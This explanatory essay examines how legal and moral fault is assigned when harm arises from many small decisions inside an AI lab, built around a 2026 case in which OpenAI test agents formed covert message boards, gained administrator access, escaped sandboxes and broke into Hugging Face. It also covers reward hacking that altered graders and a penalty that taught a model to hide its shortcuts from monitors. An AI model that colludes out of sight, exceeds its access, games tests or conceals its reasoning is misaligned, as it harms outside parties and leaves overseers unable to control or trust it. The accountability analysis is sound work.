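# Finding individual fault when harm comes from many small decisions inside an AI lab

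## What does it take to find one person at fault?

A person is individually at fault when they failed to act as they should have, given what they knew and could do at the time. Courts, public inquiries, professional bodies and employers all look for this kind of fault after accidents. The search can be short, as when a surgeon amputates the wrong leg, but it is usually long inside an AI company. Dozens or hundreds of people there choose the data, design the training, run the tests, monitor the model in use and decide when to release it, and each of them sees only a small part of this work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody at OpenAI intended it. When a model harms an outsider in this way, it may be unclear whether any one person at the company did wrong.

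### Negligence and its parts

A person is negligent if they owe someone care, take less care than a reasonable person in the same position would, and harm that person as a result. Negligence is the usual basis for accident compensation claims in the United States, Britain and other countries with English-derived law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and kills somebody.

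The victim's family must show that the driver had a duty to take care towards other people on the road, which every motorist has. They must show that the driver breached that duty, here by not looking ahead as a reasonably careful driver would have. They must also show factual cause, meaning that the collision would not have happened but for the phone. If the pedestrian ran out so late that even the most attentive driver would have hit them, the claim fails on factual cause, however badly the motorist was driving. Legal cause, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause, limits how far down the chain of consequences a court will go. Drivers are liable for injuries they could reasonably anticipate, but not for remote ones, such as a stranger losing a contract because the crash closed the road. Finally, the family must show a harm that courts recognise. Bodily injury and property damage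 qualify easily, but lost revenue on its own often does not.

That last element already causes trouble for software, because a break-in to a company's computers may cost the company money without injuring anyone or damaging property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis on which courts should deal with developers of the most advanced models. He proposes widening the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Duty itself is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because it does not require a contract between the developer and the strangers its model might hurt. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, a company or a person owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

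### The price of a precaution

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it exact comes from a dispute about a barge. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York harbor with five other barges moored outside her. A tug came to move a vessel nearby. Its deckhand and a harbormaster who worked for another company, the Grace Line, went aboard, adjusted the mooring lines and were satisfied with them. The tug had backed off about seventy-five feet when the lines gave way. All six barges drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank. Her bargee, who was responsible for looking after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

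Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the bargee's absence counted as a lack of care by the barge's owner. Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases and thought there could be none, because the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

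B < P × L

Suppose an attendant costs $50 a day, a loose barge does $100,000 of damage, and the daily chance of a breakaway is one in a thousand. The expected loss, P × L, is then $100, more than the cost of the attendant, so leaving the barge unattended is careless. On a calm day in a quiet harbor, with the chance at one in ten thousand, P × L falls to $10 and the bargee may go ashore. These figures are only illustrative. Hand gave none, and offered the algebra to "bring this notion into relief". He decided the case on the short January daylight, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges, which made it fair to expect a bargee aboard during working hours.

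The formula applies to the risk as it looked beforehand, so a disaster does not by itself prove that anyone was careless. Its result is also only as reliable as the estimate of P, and a new kind of machine may have no accident record on which to base that estimate.

### Above and below ordinary negligence

Gross negligence is a far more extreme form of ordinary negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), a standard jury instruction in that state, defines it as taking no care at all, or falling very far short of the care a reasonable person would take. Failing to guard against a danger or warn of it is not usually enough. Actively concealing a known risk can be, and so can an extreme departure from industry standards.

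The difference matters most in criminal law, where many offences require gross negligence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 592. Gross Vehicular Manslaughter*, ordinary carelessness, inattention or a mistake in judgment is not enough to convict a driver who has killed someone. The driver must have acted recklessly, in a way that created a high risk of death or great injury, and a reasonable person must have been able to see that risk. Many other crimes require a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, as well as the forbidden act.

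Vicarious liability is an employer's duty to pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the motorist with the phone was delivering parcels, the delivery company pays. The driver is still liable too. Under the Judicial Council of California's *California Jury Instruction CACI 3700 Introduction to Vicarious Responsibility* (2023), employees are always responsible for harm from their own wrongful conduct, whether or not the employer is also liable. Victims tend to pursue the company because it has more money.

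Strict liability does not require proof that anyone was careless. Someone injured by a defective product, for example, must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Some regulatory offences likewise require no guilty mind. Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes an employer liable only if an employee did wrong.

### Blame, liability and the job

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate three questions that people often treat as one after an accident: who was to blame, who is liable and whose job it was. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a person's job. Liability means that a court can punish the person or make them pay. Moral blame depends on whether the person helped to cause the outcome when they could have chosen otherwise,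 could reasonably have foreseen it, and fell short of the care or respect that people owe one another. Both liability and blame require that the person helped to cause the harm, but that alone is not enough for either.

Legal liability, blame, and responsibility for preventing an accident often don't go together. An employer may be liable for a careless employee's mistake even if it trained and supervised them well. An engineer who notices a dangerous fault in another team's work and says nothing may deserve blame without having broken a legal duty. A person whose job was to prevent the accident may have had no real chance to.

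People make this last mistake easily because the person with the job is usually the most visible. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Only the safety driver, whose role was to take over when the system failed, carried criminal liability, although the engineering failures behind the crash were well documented. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent but object that the sanction stopped with her. A person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over is in a moral crumple zone, named after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a collision. To judge whether someone is in that position, Porter and colleagues ask whether the job was clear, whether anyone could have done it with the support available, and whether it conflicted with the person's other duties. An engineer who must both ship on a fixed date and guarantee safety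 has such a conflict.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Thompson argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson still held officials personally responsible for their own contributions, and was dissatisfied with placing all the responsibility on the person at the top or on the group as a whole.

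The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem over to software in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, set out the four levels at which she found it:

- Companies produce software, and often nobody in the company is responsible for all the decisions about its development.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, and may build in parts by outsiders.
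- The finished system depends on other software systems, which may be unreliable or fit badly with it.
- Hardware contributes too, so that investigators may struggle to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine or in the connection between them.

All four can operate at once, and the event that visibly set off the harm is often far from where somebody made the decision that mattered.

Machine learning involves even more people. One group may define the task and collect the data, another may choose the type of model and the training procedure, and others may train many versions and keep the one that does best on some measure. Another group monitors the model after release. The cycle from design to testing may run several times. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, so the people who built that model are involved too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless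 regard tracing harms through these stages as a solvable technical problem.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, sees a further difficulty in the trained model itself. In most institutions, an important judgment passes through several people, and one may catch another's mistake. Training merges much of that judgment into a single set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A skewed guideline for the people who rate a model's answers can therefore affect every copy of the model at once, unless a later step prevents this.

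Under the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm cannot avoid responsibility just because another person or event was also a substantial factor. However, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

The *Anna C* case illustrates both points. Hand ruled that sharing the decision about the mooring lines with the deckhand did not excuse the harbormaster, and he saw no reason why both should not be equally liable. But he refused to blame the absent bargee for the breakaway, because there was no reason to think the other two would have listened to his protest. The bargee's absence mattered only to the sinking, since a man on board could have found the leak and called the tugs. Three companies each bore a third of the sinking loss. On the same reasoning, a junior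 tester at an AI company who stayed silent might escape liability if managers would certainly have ignored the warning.

### Machines that surprise their makers

The responsibility gap is a separate problem that writers on AI often mention alongside this one. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. As Krook (2026) summarises it in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in what they make, but a machine that runs on autonomous algorithms may act in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee. Because the manufacturer lacks control over the machine, it is hard to hold responsible, and society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

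The obstacle here is unpredictability, not the number of people involved. A programmer working alone could build a learning machine whose behavior nobody could fairly blame them for. If two hundred engineers built an ordinary payroll program, every error could be predictable and an investigator might still be unable to tell who made it. Good records of who decided what would help with the payroll program but do little to settle blame for the learning machine.

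Misalignment is the form of unpredictability that matters most in AI companies. A misaligned model pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not intend. A model is not misaligned merely because it lacks the skill for a task or does what a malicious user told it to do. Misalignment often results from how models are trained. In one common method, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and behaviour they do not want can also score highly.

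Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it circled a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and hit them repeatedly, outscoring human players without ever finishing. Similarly, a coding model graded by automatic tests may alter the tests so that a broken program passes.

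Whether such behaviour falls into Matthias's gap depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be at fault for it. According to the court decisions in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), California judges decide whether a duty exists by asking whether the general kind of event was foreseeable, and leave questions about the particular defendant and injury to the jury. An engineer who has watched earlier models exploit their scoring can expect the next one to find some loophole, without knowing which. The gap should therefore narrow as developers gain experience, at least for kinds of misbehaviour they have already seen. Porter and colleagues go further and hold that, unless responsibility can disappear, it must trace back to people and institutions. That may be right, but it does not show that any individual is at fault, because the institution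 could be the only one.

### Two forms of the puzzle

The parcel driver's crash might have involved three small lapses: the dispatcher set a schedule slightly too tight, a mechanic put off a brake inspection for a few days, and the driver glanced at the phone for a second. A court could find any of the three people negligent if their lapse made a difference, but each can reply that the crash would have happened anyway, and none came near gross negligence. A prosecutor would have to add the lapses together, which lawyers call aggregation and courts often resist.

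In the other form of the puzzle, harm follows even though nobody did anything wrong. For example, five engineers could each run a $2,000 check that is certain to reveal a particular fault in a new model. The chance of the fault is one in a hundred and the loss would be $10 million, so under Hand's formula a single check is worth $100,000. An engineer with good reason to believe the other four will check gains nothing by checking too and is not careless to skip it, but if all five reason this way, nobody checks.

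Hand reasoned that the owner of the *Anna C* should have allowed for other people's carelessness amid the harbor's "inevitable haste and bustle". Whether each of the five engineers is at fault likewise depends on what that engineer had reason to believe about the other four. If nothing gave them cause for doubt, no individual is at fault. Any fault then lies in how the company arranged its checks, or possibly with the five as a group, though philosophers dispute whether a group can be at fault when none of its members is.

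## How do many separate decisions in a lab add up to a misaligned model?

The five engineers in that example all had the same check available to them. In an AI company people usually have different jobs, so one person may know something while another has the power to act on it, and the two may never speak. The break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually detailed example, because in August 2026 OpenAI published a 38-page technical report that gives dates for many of the decisions behind the break-in, though it doesn't name the people who made them.

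### Who decides what

Researchers decide what a model should become good at. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers had trained it to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents, which are models that can use tools, such as a browser or a command line, and work through many steps without a person's help.

Other staff prepare the training tasks. Each task needs an instruction, a computer environment, and a grader, often a program, that scores the result. Infrastructure engineers run the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which agents act, and decide what each sandbox can access. At OpenAI those limits varied by workload because only some tasks needed a browser or extra software.

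Evaluation staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. They choose the tests, how long the model may work on each one, and which safeguards to leave off. Security staff respond to alerts from monitoring software. Alignment researchers study whether models do what their developers intend. They look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works.

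Above them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety and security independently of management. OpenAI describes both as reviewers of its repairs after the incident but does not say whether either approved using the experimental model beforehand. A review tied to release would not have covered this model, which only a small number of staff used internally.

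People outside the lab also contributed. The software company JFrog wrote the program that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and other outsiders created ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that the agents were being tested on when they attacked.

### Tasks without a solution

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time and looked for a way out through the package server, the machine inside OpenAI that ran JFrog's program. It failed and left a stray file on the server.

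Four days later another agent needed a protein database file for its task but didn't have it. It left a note on the package server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. From 13 May other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

Writing a task that links to online files and cutting a sandbox off from the internet are both ordinary decisions, but together they caused trouble. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of its training runs make it difficult to catch them all. Even the starting date is a little arbitrary, because 20 April is only the date of OpenAI's earliest evidence of an agent leaving a file on the server.

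The rewards made the problem worse by reinforcing workarounds. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original and submitted a copy. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting one. The agent gained administrator rights on its own machine and used them to change the time. Both answers earned a reward.

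OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it found these cases only when it investigated the incident. Monitors then reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the experimental model and found that agents probed infrastructure they had no legitimate reason to access at a rising rate as training went on. In its shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims only that rewarding this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did later. That seems about right, because the rising rate is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

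Teaching agents to work together also had a side effect. OpenAI gives some agents a tool for sharing work with one another and trains them to use it. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel. OpenAI believes they were carrying over a habit from the official tool. So the message board came partly from accidental tasks and partly from a skill the researchers had deliberately taught.

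### One shared credential

Agents needed access to the package server to install software, and OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for it. Agents could use the credential to post notes without breaking anything. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used it as the starting point for gaining administrator rights on the server.

Later events make it doubtful that the shared credential was the mistake that mattered. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had built a second message board without it. Separate credentials would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack, at least not in July, though they might have mattered earlier. The agents that built the second board had trained during the weeks when the first one was running. If separate credentials had kept the first from forming, the model might never have learned to look for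 a message board. OpenAI has published no experiment that would settle this.

### A test with the safeguards off

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Each asks a model to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tasks without the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. This is sensible, because a company that tests its models only with the classifiers on learns little about what a criminal could do after getting past them.

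It does not explain why the evaluations also ran without monitoring of the agents' chains of thought, although OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Blocking a model's actions would spoil a test of its abilities, but reading its reasoning and raising an alarm need not. The only explanation in the technical report is that monitoring had historically concentrated on coding work.

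OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had already tuned those monitors, with knowledge of the incident, to catch this kind of behaviour, so the result does not show that the monitors of June 2026 would have done as well.

The choice of tasks mattered too. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The test results behind the count of 198 existed before the attack, but OpenAI describes the count as a finding of its investigation.

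*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a higher figure from ExploitGym's creators, who estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, however the model had obtained it, so some "solved" tasks may have been impossible to solve properly.

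Someone at OpenAI also decided to give some of the agents far more room to reason than its customers get, again to find the upper limit of their ability. Agents with more room joined the message board more often. The published figures do not separate the effect of the extra room from the effect of the impossible tasks. Each probably made the other worse, since an agent that can stop early does not spend days on a hopeless task.

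Another mismatch was that the instructions told agents they would fail if they captured the flag by any route other than the specified weakness, but OpenAI's grader never checked the route. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they kept looking for ways to make their answers appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. If the instructions had matched the grader, many agents might have just handed in their flags. OpenAI would then have had misleading test scores but perhaps no break-in.

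### Warnings in May, June and July

Around 26 May, while OpenAI was still training its new research models, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not say which team it was, whom the team told or what it did next.

A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

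This looks like the moment when somebody should have stopped the test, but partly because we know what happened next. Agents taking a hacking test produce traffic that looks like hacking, and a tired responder could think the test was working as designed. Agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the evening before, but OpenAI says its responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. The responders did know, however, that the agents were communicating, though the agents were supposed to be working alone. That would be hard to mistake for a normal part of the test, unless nobody had told the responders that the agents were supposed to be alone.

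Late on 4 July the package server broke down under the volume of agent activity. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised account, altered settings and other signs that an intruder had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

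This was a quick and competent repair to a broken server. But the leaders in charge of the response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant that agents were talking to each other. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it nearly six weeks earlier. Because the leaders lacked that knowledge, they could treat the break-in as a flaw in one piece of software. Otherwise they would have had reason to suspect the models, which could be expected to look for another flaw once the first was closed.

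Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what that person knew. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

### The attack and how OpenAI found out

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, after exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software that served their sandboxes. That day they built the second message board, and over the following days OpenAI launched more batches of agents into the same evaluation. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

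Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its systems. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and some refused to join. No human at OpenAI appears in the published timeline of those three days.

According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face found and stopped the intruder without outside help, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests some days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

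An alert at 12:03 on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The alert concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's internal systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials as stolen. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the next day that Hugging Face had learned only that week who was responsible.

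In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the discovery. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself claims that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

OpenAI's technical report puts the company's own alert before the exchange with Hugging Face. Both versions can be roughly true, since OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement before its own alert went off but did not yet know the two were connected. In both, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening, which is the most important point here. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone afterwards, the company might have taken even longer to find out.

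### The decisions side by side

In this table the last column is a judgement from the published facts, not something that OpenAI has stated.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they knew | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May | Staff who ran the package server | Many workloads shared one credential | Perhaps the first message board, but not the second |
| From 8 May | Staff who prepared training tasks | Apparently not that some tasks relied on files out of the agent's reach | The faulty tasks |
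| May and June | Staff who wrote graders | Models often exploit graders, though not these particular tricks | The rewards for copied and forced answers |
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the board, and there was internet access against the rules | Training, if they had the authority or told someone who did |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a test were using a message board and moving through the network | That evaluation run |
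| 5 and 6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | An intruder had administrator control of the server; the leaders did not understand the board | The return to testing |
| 7 July | Whoever approved the restart | Not published, beyond the repairs to the server | The runs that attacked Hugging Face |
| Before and during the July runs | Staff who set up ExploitGym | Safeguards were off and agents had very long to work | Testing without monitors |
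| 19 and 20 July | Security responders | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems | Further damage, but not the attack, which had ended six days earlier |

The people near the top of the table knew least and could have changed only one of several causes. The on-call responders of 27 June come closest to having both the warning and a say in what happened next. Whether their advice fell short of reasonable care is a separate legal question. But stopping their run would not have retrained the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, so halting one run in June would have prevented the attack only if it had also led someone to ask why the agents were talking to each other. Whoever approved the restart affected what followed much more directly, but may have known less than the responders.

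### What OpenAI has not published

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which made them. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. It also let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could remove non-public information from their report.

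Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI investigated itself. Almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The sighting in May therefore fell outside the agreed dates, and they had little evidence about the decision of 27 June.

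Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. This weakens the finer details about the attacking agents' motives more than the timeline of human decisions, which rests on OpenAI's own records.

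Anyone can read what an agent wrote to itself as it decided whether to join the attack, but no employee's reasoning is public. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the on-call staff of 27 June had instructions for such a case, whether they had the authority to halt a research run or only to advise, or whether someone was pressing them to keep it going. Individual fault depends on these facts. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep them private, including fairness to its staff and the lawsuits.

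On the same day in August, OpenAI wrote in a technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a public summary that they "should have". Only the summary's wording admits a shortfall, and neither statement attributes it to a person. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

### One misplaced penalty

Some of these failures take only a few decisions. An engineer might add a penalty to a training run to discourage the model from taking shortcuts, and accidentally apply it to the model's written reasoning as well. The model may then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone counting the shortcuts it admits to would see the number fall, and might think the penalty had worked.

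The engineer in this example makes one mistake in one training run, and it damages the evidence that monitoring staff rely on. A colleague who later read the model's reasoning would have grounds to think the model safer. If that colleague then approved the model for wider use, they would be acting reasonably on evidence that the engineer had unknowingly spoiled.

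## Can a group do wrong when no member does?

The engineer who misplaced the penalty made a mistake that an investigator could find. A committee can reach a bad decision without any such mistake, because of how it combines its members' opinions. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit later extended it to other groups and called it the discursive dilemma.

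### A release vote

Suppose three reviewers decide whether an AI company may release a model. The company's policy allows release only if the tests covered the dangerous behaviour and the result is under a fixed limit. The reviewers disagree.

| Reviewer | Did the tests cover the behaviour? | Is the result under the limit? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
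| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each question and then applies the policy, both questions pass by two to one and the company releases the model, although two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. If the reviewers vote directly on release, they refuse by two to one. The committee would then have to explain why it is holding back a model that satisfies the policy according to the majority view on each question.

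In 2002 Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List proved that this problem is general. No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question. At least one of these conditions must be dropped. The question-by-question vote drops the last one, since nobody votes on release itself.

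A manager who chose the question-by-question vote was not obviously careless. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the model meets both conditions, the question-by-question vote releases it about 80% of the time, and a direct vote only about 70%. If the result is under the limit but the tests missed the dangerous behaviour, the question-by-question vote wrongly releases the model about 9% of the time, against 7% for a direct vote. A manager who fears wrongful releases much more than delays should therefore prefer the direct vote.

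Now suppose the model harms someone because the tests missed the behaviour. Chen was right about the tests, and Ana and Boris were wrong. If Ana and Boris didn't read the test plan properly, they are at fault in the ordinary way. If they read it carefully and still got it wrong, it is hard to blame anyone.

Ana at least wanted the release, so a critic can direct the complaint to her. In Pettit's own example, which Braham and van Hees (2009) describe in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, nobody wants the outcome. Three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker says no to a different question, so all three oppose the pay cut, yet every question passes by two to one and the cut goes ahead. The release vote would work the same way if the policy also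 required that the company could withdraw the model quickly, and only Ana doubted that it could.

### How far the outcome turned on one person

Each reviewer might plead that they had only one vote in three. In 2004 two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how far an outcome turned on one person. Count the fewest other things that would have to change before that person's act alone decided the outcome, and call the number k. The person's degree of responsibility is then

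1 / (k + 1)

If the person's act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

In an election won by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5 and the remaining voter would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to almost 2 in the first election and to 6 in the second. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the measure, they do not behave like probabilities.

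The same method works for approvals. If a release needs m approvals and n people independently approve, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(n − m + 1), so extra approvals lower each person's degree only if the release could have gone ahead without them. When a model needs five signatures and gets five, each signer has degree 1, because any one of them could have stopped the release. Requiring a sixth signature would not lower anyone's degree. When three signatures are enough and five people sign, each signer's degree falls to 1/3.

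If the other four signers copied the first, the first signer's refusal alone would have stopped the release, so that person's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1. An investigator therefore has to know who was following whom.

In the release vote in the table, Boris was one of only two reviewers who voted yes on coverage, so a no from him would have blocked the release. A no from Chen on the limit, or from Ana on either question, would also have blocked it. The result is uncomfortable because all three have degree 1 for a release that two of them opposed.

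Chockler and Halpern accept that their measure is crude. A lone voter who wins an election 1 to 0 has the same degree of responsibility as each winning voter in a 100 to 99 election, though responsibility seems more spread out in the larger one. The measure also leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done. American courts might not divide responsibility this way. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it, each person has degree 1/2. If one of them has no money, the owner can still recover the full $100 from the other.

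### What the person believed

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could expect to have, given what they believed before acting. This is the average of their degree of responsibility in each situation they thought possible, weighted by the probability of that situation. In Chockler and Halpern's example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

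The degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, their degree of blame is 0 based on their actual beliefs. But if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked, it is high based on the beliefs they ought to have had. In a negligence case, the lawyers would therefore argue mainly about what the doctor should have known.

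This helps with the five engineers who each skipped a $2,000 check because they expected the others to run it. Any one check would have revealed the fault, so each engineer has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their blame depends on how likely it seemed that all four colleagues would skip theirs. If each colleague independently had a one in ten chance of skipping, that probability is one in ten thousand. The expected loss without any checks was $100,000, so one engineer's check was worth about $10, and skipping it was reasonable. If each colleague had a one in two chance of skipping, the probability is one in sixteen and the check was worth $6,250, so skipping it was careless. Skipping becomes careless once each colleague's chance of skipping exceeds about 38%.

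However, the colleagues' choices are not independent. All five have the same incentives, so an engineer who finds a reason to skip the check should expect the others to find it too. The chance that everyone skips is then much higher than multiplying their separate chances would give. A thoughtful engineer would check, or at least ask, so there is less room for blameless harm than the story suggested.

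The break-in at Hugging Face shows how one person can have more responsibility than another but deserve less blame. Refusing to restart testing on 7 July would have been enough to prevent the attack, unless somebody had overruled the refusal, so whoever approved the restart has a degree of responsibility of 1. Halting the June run would have prevented the attack only if at least one other thing had also changed, so the on-call responders have a degree of at most 1/2. But the responders could deserve more blame, because they knew about the message board and the person who approved the restart may not have.

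### Does some responsibility go missing?

When all three workers oppose the pay cut, the families who suffer from it have a complaint but apparently nobody to blame. Pettit concludes that they can blame the group itself. In his view a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can form a judgement about that choice, and can act on the judgement. An organised committee or company can do all of this, and its judgement may differ from every member's.

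Pettit adds that if we hold only individuals responsible, there will be a "deficit in the accounting books". *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* lists Peter French, Christopher Kutz and David Copp among others who raise this worry. Pettit also argues that people who knew that nobody would answer for a group's decisions could organise their work to escape blame.

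Philosophers call a bad outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void. Braham and van Hees doubt that the pay cut is one. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, their act was one of its causes, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. Each worker could have voted no on all three questions, even those where they thought the answer was yes. None did, so if tactical voting is acceptable, all three are responsible. In the release vote, Boris could have blocked the model by falsely saying that the tests missed the behaviour.

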